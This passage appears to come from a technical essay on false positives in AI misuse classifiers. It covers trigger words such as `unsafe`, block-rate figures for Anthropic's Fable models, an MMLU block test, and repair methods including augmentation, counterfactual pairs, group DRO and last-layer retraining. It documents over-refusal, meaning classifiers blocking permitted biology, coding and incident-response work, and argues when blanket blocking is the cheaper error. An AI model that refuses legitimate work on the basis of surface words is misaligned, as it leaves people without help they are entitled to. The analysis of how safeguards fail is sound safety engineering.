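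They simulated several faults to see which metrics would detect them. A large upward shift in one group's scores lowered the BPSN AUC to 0.76 and raised both equality gaps to 0.5. A smaller upward shift left the BPSN AUC at 0.99, but the equality gaps still reached 0.42. The subgroup AUC was 1.0 both times, because adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change their order. A developer who checked only the subgroup AUC for requests containing "exploit" would therefore miss a constant penalty on the word.

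Borkan and colleagues note that a small shift in scores may not matter in every application, since one threshold can still separate harmful from harmless items in both groups. But in a misuse classifier with a wide safety margin, a small shift is enough to block harmless requests, because the developer sets the threshold well inside the range of harmless scores. The equality gap for harmless requests is therefore at least as important as the BPSN AUC. In another simulation, one group's scores were more spread out but had the same average, and all five metrics looked normal. The metrics could therefore also miss a word that raised some harmless scores and lowered others.

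Their results for Perspective show why a developer needs more than one metric. They tested it on about 77,000 simple sentences generated from templates containing 50 identity terms. In an early version, the term "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. Among sentences that used the word, the classifier almost always scored toxic ones above non-toxic ones, but it scored a non-toxic sentence with the word above a toxic sentence without it 57% of the time.

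Jigsaw retrained the system to reduce this bias, which weakened its reaction to such words but didn't remove it. The BPSN AUC rose to 0.91, but the equality gap for non-toxic sentences fell only from 0.5 to 0.45, so those with the word still scored higher than those without it in about 95% of comparisons. For "gay", the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84, while the gap fell only from 0.48 to 0.47.

The improvement was clear on real comments under 100 characters but much smaller on real comments of all lengths, probably because Jigsaw had concentrated on short comments. Similarly, a developer who retests a repaired classifier only on short prompts may overestimate how well it will work in long coding sessions.

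These metrics compare different requests, so a low BPSN AUC for `unsafe` could come from the classifier reacting to low-level code in general rather than to the word itself. They are useful for choosing which words to test with matched pairs.

### What an average rate hides

A classifier can have a low false positive rate overall and still fail badly on requests with trigger words. Suppose, with invented figures, that trigger words occur in 5% of harmless requests. The classifier wrongly blocks 16% of those and 0.2% of the rest:

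overall false positive rate = 0.05 × 16% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.99%

A developer who sees only the overall rate of about 1% can't distinguish this classifier from one that blocks 1% of every kind of harmless request. Out of 100,000 harmless requests, it blocks 990, and 800 of those come from the 5,000 that contain trigger words. A harmless request is therefore 80 times as likely to be blocked if it contains a trigger word (16% versus 0.2%), which mostly affects people whose work involves these words. Reporting the two rates separately would reveal the difference.

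Rates per request can also make blocks sound rarer than they are for people who use coding agents, which may call the model hundreds of times in one task. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one block in a session of 200 requests is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The classifier's decisions are unlikely to be independent, because an agent may send the same file to the model repeatedly. A block rate of 0.1% per request affects only 0.1% of sessions if the blocks all fall in sessions where the classifier blocks every request, but 20% if no session has more than one block. To convert between per-request and per-session rates, a reader needs to know how long the sessions were and how the blocks were spread among them.

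### Block rates for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes blocks on harmful requests, so it isn't a false positive rate, though users have since treated it as one of about 5%. It also combines the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train a competitor), and it counts sessions instead of requests. If decisions were independent, a rate of 5% per session would mean about 0.5% per request in sessions of ten requests, and about 0.03% in sessions of 200.

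Later figures describe changes, and each uses a different measure:

| Comparison | What Anthropic counted | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session | About 60% fewer |
| Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 | Cyber blocks in early testing on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork | About 60% fewer |
| Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 | All blocks in the same testing | About 55% fewer |

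Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes the first reduction partly to a policy change, which allowed users to look for software vulnerabilities. The same announcement also describes the result as 60% fewer false positives. Interventions and false positives are different quantities, and the choice between them affects what the figure means. Consider an invented set of 100 interventions on Fable 5:

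| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on vulnerability finding | 60 | 0 |
| Blocks on debugging and other benign work | 30 | 30 |
| Blocks on requests that both policies restrict | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Interventions fall by 60% in this example, but the classifier still makes all the same mistakes on benign work. The actual change was probably better. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic describes sampling cyber-related traffic from two older models and using a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this traffic than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

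That comparison is the best published evidence that Fable 5.1 makes fewer mistakes on benign work, because its labels come from the policy. It can't show whether trigger words became less of a problem, since a labelling model with the same shortcut would have excluded many of the harmless sessions that contain them. Fable 5.1's classifiers also got the maximum score on Anthropic's set of harmful examples, so the company could have raised the threshold somewhat without lowering that score.

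Anthropic also doesn't say how Fable 5.1's threshold compares with Fable 5's. It chose a "wider safety margin" because of the model's stronger cyber skills, but that could mean wider than Fable 5's or only wider than Opus 5's. If the margin was wider than Fable 5's, Anthropic must have reduced blocks on defensive work by improving the classifier's scores.

The 60% reduction also depends on the baseline. After a reported bypass in June 2026, Anthropic retrained its cyber classifier, which then flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Made with Fable 5.1* compares the new safeguards with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the stricter June version, some of the reduction may only have reversed the earlier increase, whose size Anthropic did not publish.

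Counting interventions per session can also understate the effect of a trigger word in a project file. A blocked conversation stays on Opus 4.8, so a file that would set off Fable's classifier on every request may count as one intervention, and fixing that fault would lower the total by only one.

Users' choices can change the average too. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. If the most frequently blocked users moved their work elsewhere, blocks per session in live traffic would fall without any change to the classifier. This would matter only if Anthropic compared traffic from different periods instead of running both sets of safeguards on the same requests.

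Pogorelec reports that the figures for Fable 5.2 come from early testing. Penetration testing and exploit generation remained blocked, and Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. A better classifier or a higher threshold therefore seems a likelier explanation than it was for Fable 5.1, but a total can't be used to tell which. Multiplying the two reductions gives only an unreliable estimate, 84% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5, because one reduction is an average per Claude Code session and the other covers three products.

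Even a real 60% cut in false positives could leave the relative gap between users unchanged. In the invented example with trigger words, cutting both false positive rates by 60% would lower them to 6.4% and 0.08%, so requests with trigger words would still be 80 times as likely to be wrongly blocked as those without. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing block rates for matched pairs of requests that the policy allows, one with words from a list of suspected triggers and one without.

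### The 120-question test

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* avoids some of these problems by using a fixed set of public questions. The set has 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic knowledge. A program submitted each question separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and counted explicit policy errors as blocks. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 (36%).

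| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

The overall figure depends mainly on the choice of subjects. It might have been close to 100% if all the questions had been about biology, and close to zero if they had all been about philosophy, so it isn't an estimate of how often the safeguards block ordinary users.

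Anthropic had blocked this material on purpose, although the write-up calls the result a misfire. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and it later confirmed that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". The blocked questions included a harmless one about natural selection in giraffes. The false positive rate in this test was 36% if we count every blocked benign prompt, but it may have been zero if we count only uses the classifier is not intended to block. After Anthropic narrowed the biology policy in August, blocking the giraffe question would have been a false positive under either definition.

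The write-up also emphasizes that Fable 5's safeguards blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions. With 15 questions in each subject, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample.

None of the 15 computer security questions was blocked. This is useful evidence, because a filter that blocked every text with a common security term would probably have stopped at least one. But with so few questions, the true block rate for such material could still be as high as 22%. The questions also test textbook knowledge, while most complaints about the cyber classifier involve source code and long agent sessions, so a classifier could allow all 15 questions and still flag `unsafe` in a Rust file.

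A policy as broad as the original biology rule can also hide a shortcut. If nearly every request about biology is restricted, a classifier that reacts to words such as "mutation" and "population" will almost always make the intended decision. Matched pairs within biology help little, because replacing the biological words usually changes the subject. A tester can instead use the same words in a different subject. For example, the code for a genetic algorithm that plans delivery routes is full of "mutation", "population" and "chromosome". If the classifier blocks that code but allows the same program with neutral variable names, it has learned to react to the words. The developer should fix that before narrowing the policy, because otherwise the shortcut would cause false positives on biology questions that the new rules allow.

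## Repairing the training data and the training method

A developer who has confirmed that a word causes false positives can change the examples that the classifier learns from or how much each example counts during training. Changing the examples has worked better so far, and one popular training method works mainly by rebalancing them.

### Adding harmless text that contains the word

The simplest repair is to add harmless examples that contain the shortcut word. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw tried this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). Their toxicity classifier, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man" because "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

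In "Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification", Dixon et al. added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to a toxicity classifier's training data, enough to bring the toxic share for each of the most affected terms down to the share in the whole dataset. They balanced short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They assumed that article text was harmless instead of paying people to label it, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were harmless.

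To measure the effect, they took each identity term's false positive rate, FPRₜ, and added up the distances from the overall rate:

Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9. With only about 50 terms, the sum for a single classifier could not exceed about 50, so the published figures presumably add together all ten training runs. If so, the average distance fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, which is an improvement but leaves most of the problem in place. Adding 4,620 random article passages did not help (the sum was 77.7), so the gain came from the terms in the added text and not just from the extra text. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

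The number of examples to add follows from the counts. If *h* harmful and *b* benign examples contain the word, and harmful examples make up a share π of the whole dataset, the developer needs about

*h*(1 − π)/π − *b*

more benign ones. In the invented `unsafe` data, with 300 harmful and 20 benign examples and π at one half, that is 280. This is a stronger correction than the 80 or so examples that would have matched real traffic, where the keyword is still three times as common in harmful requests. Adding 280 removes the keyword's value as evidence on average, while adding 80 gives it its proper weight. A classifier that recognises purpose well should do fine with either, but a cheap probe that can detect little else would do better with 80.

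### How InjecGuard finds and repairs its trigger words

Dixon and colleagues had to list the terms by hand. Li and Liu automated that step for their prompt-injection detector, InjecGuard:

1. They trained a detector in the ordinary way, mostly on 20 public datasets of injections and harmless prompts.
2. They gave the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an injection, so they treated any token that the detector flagged as a trigger.
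3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, and a language model checked the results.
4. They added the texts to the original data and trained a new detector from scratch.

The search takes one query per token and can find words nobody would suspect. It misses cues that work only in combination, such as a cluster of memory-management terms that are each harmless alone.

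Li and Liu also trained versions without some of the steps. The error rates below are calculated from their accuracy figures. "Format attacks" are a few hundred generated injections in formats such as JSON, email and log files, which the public datasets rarely included.

| Training | NotInject prompts wrongly flagged | Other harmless text wrongly flagged | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
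| With format attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With format attacks, then further training on the harmless texts | 31.9% | 17.9% | 74.8% |
| With format attacks and harmless texts, from scratch | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Training on the format attacks improved detection but made the trigger-word problem considerably worse. Anthropic's June retraining of its cyber classifier had a similar side effect. Developers who add harmful examples should probably add harmless ones with the same vocabulary and format at the same time.

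Adding the harmless texts and retraining from scratch cut the NotInject errors by about two thirds. Detection rose slightly, so the detector had not simply become more lenient. Further training of the existing detector costs less than retraining a large classifier from scratch, but it helped much less, for reasons that aren't clear. Li and Liu also tried an existing regularisation method that discourages reliance on shortcuts during training. It reduced the NotInject errors almost as much, to 13.3%, but detection fell from 76.0% to 65.5%.

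The NotInject result may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the repair texts and the test prompts, using the same instructions and the same one-, two- and three-word scheme. The retrained detector may have partly learned to recognize that model's harmless sentences. The smaller improvement on other harmless text, from 18.6% to 14.3%, is better evidence of a general gain. Liu's later test, in which the same detector would have interrupted 60% of AgentDojo's tasks, suggests that the gain did not extend to structured tool outputs.

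### A repair that works only on text like itself

Shire and Kim tested this concern directly. They added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data of two neural detectors and retrained each one five times. They then measured false positives on 600 harmless prompts written for their benchmark and on 872 from public collections:

| Harmless test prompts | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
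|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The repair almost eliminated errors on prompts that resembled the added ones, but it had no measurable effect on DeBERTa's errors on the public prompts. DistilBERT improved by 7 points on the public prompts, but this result varied too much between training runs to be conclusive. A developer who pooled the two test sets would have seen DeBERTa's false positive rate fall from 38% to 18% and might have wrongly concluded that the repair had solved about half the problem.

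Shire and Kim tried adding 100, 200, 300 and 419 prompts of the same kind, but found no trend in the errors on public prompts. Sentence structure may be part of the cause. Before the repair, DeBERTa wrongly flagged 59% of the public prompts that were structured like instructions, such as those asking the model to "act as" somebody, and 25% of the others. Adding harmless examples that use suspicious words in descriptive sentences might not stop the classifier from relying on instruction-like structure.

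They did not try repair examples from public collections, which seems the obvious next experiment. An AI company is better placed than academic researchers to collect real examples, because its own traffic contains harmless requests that the classifier blocked. For the `unsafe` keyword, 280 real requests from Rust programmers, with their compiler errors and untidy files, would probably help more than thousands of generated ones.

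### Training on counterfactual pairs

Adding harmless text reduces a classifier's reliance only on words that the developer has found. Counterfactual pairs can also reduce its reliance on words that nobody has listed. To make a pair, an editor changes the text of a training example just enough to reverse its label, as in a contrast set. The developer then trains on both versions.

Suppose *h* harmful and *b* benign examples contain some irrelevant word. If editors reverse the label of each one and keep the word, *h* + *b* examples with the word now have each label, so

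P(harmful | word) = (*h* + *b*) / 2(*h* + *b*) = 1/2

whatever the original imbalance was. The 300 harmful and 20 benign examples with `unsafe` would become 320 of each, and the same would happen to every other token that the editors left alone.

Kaushik and colleagues found that this worked well on film reviews. Adding the rewritten reviews to the training data raised their simple word-weighing classifier's accuracy on rewritten reviews from 51% to 87%. Training on the same total number of reviews, all unedited, reached only 54%. Words such as "romantic" and "horror" stopped predicting the verdict. On original reviews, the classifier trained on both kinds did slightly worse, scoring 83.7% compared with 85.1% for the one trained on unedited reviews alone.

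The pairs also helped on text from other sources. After training on them, BERT scored between 3.6 and 5.1 points higher on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts than after training on the same number of unedited film reviews. Each rewritten review took a worker about five minutes and cost 65 cents. Editing cybersecurity requests would cost much more, since the editors would have to know the subject and the policy.

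Later tests on natural language inference were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 examples from Kaushik and colleagues' set of original and edited sentence pairs, and separately on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. The edited data gave no advantage on MultiNLI, which has more varied texts. Training on it did produce better results than training on only the 1,700 original examples that workers had edited, but a developer could have gained as much by collecting more ordinary examples.

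The ordinary set's more varied wording may explain this. It contained about 60,200 distinct four-word sequences, while the edited set contained about 42,500 because a minimal edit repeats most of the sentence. On test items with an irrelevant negation added, models trained on the edited data did worse than models trained on the 1,700 original examples. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

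### How small edits move the shortcut

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why this can happen. The calculation that cancels an irrelevant word also cancels any relevant word that the editors left unchanged. In their example, the premise mentions two children eating pizza. An editor turns "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears under both labels, so the pair teaches a classifier to rely on the verb and not the number. The classifier may then miss the contradiction in a sentence about three children. Using a simple linear model, Joshi and He prove that editing only some of the relevant features can make a classifier perform worse than one trained without edited examples.

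They confirmed this by sorting real edits by type and training RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples.

| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on word replacements | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Pairs made by inserting words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but reduced it elsewhere. The edits were meant to remove artifacts, but they strengthened one of the best-known ones, since a higher share of sentences with negation words were contradictions in the full edited dataset than in the original data. On test items where negation did not signal a contradiction, training on the edited data gave 49.6% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for ordinary data.

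The same could easily happen with misuse data. If editors usually make a malware request harmless by replacing "write" with "explain", `unsafe` and "payload" will appear equally often under both labels and stop predicting the label, but the verb will become the new shortcut. The classifier might then block a programmer's request to write an ordinary file parser.

Varying the edits reduces this risk. When Joshi and He increased the number of edit types and kept the dataset at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) supports the same conclusion for sentiment. It used a language model to produce looser rewrites instead of minimal edits, and models trained on these rewrites did better on most datasets from other sources than models trained on Kaushik and colleagues' crowd-written edits. We would therefore use minimal edits for testing, where they isolate a cause,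 and looser rewrites for training.

Counterfactual pairs also require that the difference between misuse and legitimate use can appear in the text. If two people with different purposes would send the same request, no edit can teach a classifier to separate them, and the developer needs extra context or verified access instead.

### Anthropic's rewrite of the biology rules

In August 2026, Anthropic announced an 85% drop in biology fallbacks, the largest published improvement to a deployed misuse classifier. The drop came from new rules as well as new data.

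The rewrite allowed whole kinds of request that the launch version had blocked on purpose, including questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still cause a fallback, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

Developers of cyber classifiers can benefit from writing the exceptions in detail. A rule as general as "allow benign programming" will probably produce generic examples about websites and spreadsheets. A rule that lists compiler errors in `unsafe` blocks, crash reports with memory addresses and functions called `parse_payload` adds the missing vocabulary to the harmless examples. Anthropic hasn't published the new constitution or examples of the training data, so outsiders cannot see how detailed its exceptions are.

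The announcement also gives no detection rate for harmful requests from before or after the change, only Anthropic's assurance that the classifier still generally triggers. The 85% figure can't show whether the classifier misses more of these requests, because they are too rare to affect it noticeably. If 100,000 fallbacks included 20 requests from people seeking a weapon, a classifier that let half of those 20 through would lower the total by only 0.01%. Anthropic may have good security reasons for withholding its detection rates, but without those rates, the announcement is evidence that a rewrite can greatly reduce blocks, not that it can do so without reducing safety.

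### Giving less weight to examples that a word predicts

A developer who cannot collect better examples can change the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all *n* examples:

L = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy error on example *i*. Every example counts equally, so 300 harmful requests with `unsafe` outweigh 20 benign ones.

Joshi and He describe a family of methods that first train a deliberately limited model and then correct for what it predicts. In a simple version, the limited model sees only which words occur, and *bᵢ* is the probability it gives to the correct label of example *i*. The main classifier then minimises

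L = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1 − *bᵢ*) ℓᵢ

The better an example's vocabulary alone predicts its label, the less the example contributes to training. Suppose the word-only model uses only the keyword `unsafe` and gives every request containing it a 93.75% chance of being harmful, matching the share in the data. Each of the 300 harmful requests then has a weight of 0.0625, and each of the 20 benign ones has a weight of 0.9375. Both groups have a total weight of 18.75, so the keyword no longer favours either label.

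This method needs no labels beyond "allow" and "block", but it has two serious drawbacks. First, the 320 requests now have a combined weight of only 37.5, half of it on 20 benign requests that may be unusual in other ways. Second, the word-only model will also predict the label well from "ransomware", so the method gives little weight to many of the clearest harmful examples. Eisenstein's objection applies because the objective does not distinguish a spurious word from a relevant one.

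The method will also give a high weight to a harmful request that someone labelled "benign" by mistake, because its vocabulary contradicts its label. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) compares methods that include KNN-RAD, which corrects suspicious labels by looking at similar examples before it retrains. Cybersecurity experts often disagree about labels, so a developer should have people recheck the highest-weighted examples first.

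### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into groups and works on whichever group currently has the highest average error. Its objective is

min_θ max_g (1/*n*_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓᵢ(θ)

where θ stands for the classifier's weights and *n*_g is the number of examples in group *g*. For one suspected word, the groups are the four cells of a full contrast set.

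Suppose a classifier misclassifies only the 20 harmless requests with `unsafe` in the invented data. Its average error rate is 20 in 20,000, or 0.1%, so ordinary training does little to correct these errors. Its error rate in the worst group is 100%, so group DRO will optimize only for that group until the rate falls.

Every training example needs a group label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists the difficulty of obtaining these labels as a basic limitation of group-based methods. This is less of a problem for trigger words than for images, because a program can find every file that contains `unsafe` in seconds. It is still a problem for shortcuts that a program can't search for, such as a general reaction to low-level code. Some methods, such as SSA and GIC, infer the groups instead and then apply group DRO (*Mitigating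 Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, 2025). Just Train Twice, an older method, uses the examples that a first model gets wrong as a substitute for the minority groups.

Small groups are a harder problem because a large network can memorise 20 requests, which brings the training error in that group to zero without teaching it anything about Rust. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore used unusually strong regularisation, which penalises large weights and makes memorising harder. With *k* suspected words there are 2^(*k*+1) groups, so ten words would split 20,000 examples into 2,048 groups averaging fewer than ten examples each. A developer with a long list of trigger words would have to merge them into one group or treat a few at a time.

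### Retraining only the last layer

In a typical neural classifier, the early layers turn a text into a list of features and the last layer adds up those features to produce a score. The network may already have features that reflect a request's purpose, but give too much weight to the ones that reflect its vocabulary. If so, a developer can keep the early layers and retrain only the last.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this with a set of examples that the network has not trained on and that contains equally many from each group. If *f* stands for the frozen layers and *w* for the last layer's weights, it minimises

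min_w (1/(*Gm*)) Σ_g Σ_{i in g} ℓ(*w* · *f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

where *G* is the number of groups, *m* is the number of examples in each, and *yᵢ* is the label of text *xᵢ*. Only this smaller set needs group labels. But the smallest group limits its size. In the 2026 reproducibility study, one dataset had 93 examples in its smallest group, which left 4 × 93 = 372 for retraining. The `unsafe` data would leave 80, far too few to set the hundreds of weights in a typical last layer reliably.

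A variant called automatic feature reweighting (AFR) needs no group labels for retraining. It gives each example a weight proportional to

β_y exp(−γ *p̂ᵢ*)

where *p̂ᵢ* is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, γ controls how strongly the method favours hard examples, and β_y corrects for unequal numbers of harmful and benign examples. With γ at 4, an example that the network got wrong with a *p̂* of 0.06 counts about 34 times as much as one it got right at 0.94. AFR resembles the word-only method, but it uses the classifier's own mistakes in place of a separate model's predictions.

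Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why these methods work. Earlier researchers had reported gains even when the retraining set seemed as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that retraining had some special advantage. Hill and colleagues first suspected that ordinary training gives nearly the same features to all training examples with the same label, but not to new examples. They tested for this effect and did not find it within the usual length of training.

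They then varied the balance between groups in both stages on four standard datasets. One contains online comments in which mentions of identity groups correlate with toxicity, and another is MultiNLI, where negation words are the shortcut. Retraining clearly improved accuracy in the worst group only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original data. Accuracy after retraining on a given balance was also very close to that of ordinary training with the same balance, particularly on the comments. According to Hill and colleagues, AFR works for the same reason, because its weights make the groups more balanced without using group labels.

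On MultiNLI, ordinary training did better in the worst group than any version of last-layer retraining compared under standard class balancing. Equal groups were also not the best choice for that dataset when the balance was controlled directly. Developers should therefore try several proportions rather than assume that 50:50 is right.

These results suggest that last-layer retraining takes little compute but still depends on better data. The data can be synthetic, at least for images. *SAGE* (2026) generated images of the rare combinations and retrained the last layer on them, which improved accuracy on the worst group without a large loss in average accuracy. A text version would have to avoid the recognisable style of generated requests, which may have inflated InjecGuard's scores.

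| Method | Group labels needed | Main difficulty with `unsafe` |
|---|---|---|
| Down-weighting by a word-only model | None | Also gives less weight to relevant words such as "ransomware" |
| Group DRO | For every training example | Can memorise the 20 benign examples |
| DFR | For the retraining set only | Only 20 examples per group |
| AFR | None | Gives high weight to mislabelled examples |

All four methods depend on the same 20 benign requests, so writing or collecting a few hundred more would help whichever one the developer chose. The last-layer methods are also limited to features the network has already learned. If the keyword made training so easy that the network never learned to recognise a repair request, reweighting the last layer won't add that ability.

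### Why deleting the word is a poor repair

Replacing a trigger word in the training data with a neutral placeholder accomplishes almost nothing. If a program replaces `unsafe` with the same symbol everywhere, 300 of the 320 requests with the symbol are still harmful, so the classifier will learn to react to the symbol instead.

A developer could replace many words with one placeholder or delete the keyword, but raw pointers, calls to C libraries and names such as `get_unchecked` would remain. These occur in mostly the same files as the keyword, so a classifier can learn them as the shortcut instead, as happened with other features when Fomin removed the ones he suspected.

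Deletion also removes information that the classifier needs. Kaushik and colleagues deleted from the original training reviews the passages that workers had edited, which were mostly the parts that expressed an opinion. BERT, trained on the remaining text, scored 49% on complete reviews, no better than guessing. Three simpler classifiers scored between 58% and 60%, so they had learned some shortcuts from the remaining text, even though it was compatible with either verdict.

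The equivalent in misuse data would be to delete the word "ransomware". To learn when that word matters, a classifier must be trained on both harmful and harmless requests that contain it, so the developer has to add examples.

### A release check for a repaired classifier

Any of these repairs can reduce false positives by making the classifier miss more harmful requests, and some training changes make both errors worse. In Li and Zhao's tests, undefended models detected 82.7% of attacks, while defence-trained versions let 62% to 73% through and refused more harmless documentation. A developer should therefore compare the old and new classifiers on all four cells before release. Here are invented results for two possible repairs:

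| Requests | Old classifier | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless with `unsafe`: blocked | 20% | 3% | 5% |
| Harmless without `unsafe`: blocked | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful with `unsafe`: missed | 2% | 15% | 4% |
| Harmful without `unsafe`: missed | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Repair A makes the classifier much worse at recognising harmful Rust code, as the third row shows. Adding far more than 280 harmless examples could cause this, because the classifier would learn to treat the keyword as evidence of safety. A developer who measured only false positives would still prefer Repair A. The overall miss rate also looks acceptable, rising only from 5.9% to 6.3%, because just 3% of harmful requests contain the keyword. Repair B is the one to release, provided the developer accepts its smaller increase in misses. Some increase is likely with any repair, since the old classifier caught a few harmful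 requests only because they contained the keyword.

The developer has to choose a new threshold before making this comparison. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times and picked each threshold by the same rule, the thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Keeping the old threshold after retraining could therefore make a good repair look bad or a bad one look good. A fair method is to set both classifiers to miss the same share of harmful requests overall and compare the cells. Training the repaired classifier several times also shows whether an improvement is larger than the usual variation between runs.

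The harmless requests should include some from sources that contributed nothing to the repair. The developer should report results on these separately, because a pooled figure would have hidden the failure that Shire and Kim found. Some requests should contain other suspected words, in case the classifier now relies on those instead, and the set should include full coding sessions as well as short prompts. As a control, the developer can train another version with the same number of random harmless examples, as Dixon and colleagues did. If that version improves just as much, the choice of words did not cause the improvement.

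The cell for harmful requests with the word will usually be the smallest, which limits how much the check can prove. If a classifier misses none of *n* such requests, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The invented held-out set contained about 60 harmful requests with `unsafe`, so a classifier that caught them all could still have a miss rate of about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such requests.

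## When the text does not reveal the intent

Better training can teach a classifier to use everything that a text reveals about its sender's purpose, but it cannot provide information that the text leaves out. For example, an attacker who wants to break into unpatched servers and a defender who wants to confirm that a patch works may send the same request for a program that demonstrates a published vulnerability.

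### Two senders, one text

A classifier that sees only the text has to treat identical texts alike. Let *q*(*x*) be the harmful share of all requests with the text *x*. If the classifier allows *x*, it is wrong about a share *q*(*x*) of those requests, and if it blocks *x*, it is wrong about the rest. Even the best possible classifier therefore has an error rate of

minimum error = Σₓ P(*x*) min(*q*(*x*), 1 − *q*(*x*))

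where P(*x*) is the share of all requests that have the text *x*. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people send the same request and 1,000 of them are attackers. Allowing it misses 1,000 attackers, while blocking it refuses 99,000 defenders. Blocking half at random misses 500 and refuses 49,500. More training examples would only give the classifier a more precise estimate that 1% of the senders are attackers.

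This limit exists only if the correct label depends on something outside the text, such as whether the user is authorised to do high-risk dual-use work. Anthropic's July policy for Fable 5 blocks that work for everyone, so a classifier can follow the policy perfectly from the text alone. The 99,000 defenders still get no help, but blocking them no longer counts as a false positive.

Most lexical shortcuts are unrelated to this limit. A request to fix a crash in `parse_payload` contains plenty of evidence that it is harmless, and a classifier that blocks it has failed to use that evidence.

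It can be hard to tell which problem a user has run into. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after the July break-in, the company's staff tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions by the attacking agents. The models' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit payloads. The company concluded that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

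That conclusion may be too favorable to the guardrails. The commands were the attacker's own text, but asking a model to reconstruct a timeline from a log is different from asking it to carry out an attack. Anthropic's July policy, for example, lists log analysis and incident response as benign. Hugging Face did not name the providers or publish the blocked requests, so a lexical shortcut or a wide safety margin could also explain the blocking.

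### When blocking everyone is the cheaper mistake

If no classifier can separate two senders, the developer has to choose which mistake to make. Suppose a missed attack costs *C* times as much as a refused harmless request. Blocking is then cheaper whenever

*q* > 1 / (*C* + 1)

With *C* at 1,000, the developer should block any text for which more than about 0.1% of senders are attackers. In the example above, refusing 99,000 defenders causes a loss of 99,000 units, while missing 1,000 attackers causes a loss of a million.

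*C* is probably large. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. A refusal also does less harm when a weaker model answers instead, as on Fable 5.

Under the same rule, a cautious developer has more reason to worry about shortcuts. In the earlier invented deployment, about 0.03% of requests containing `unsafe` were harmful, which is below the 0.1% cutoff, so the developer should allow them. A classifier that kept the exaggerated likelihood ratio from its training data would estimate 0.15% and block them. If *C* were only 10, the cutoff would be about 9%, and the classifier would allow them despite the exaggeration.

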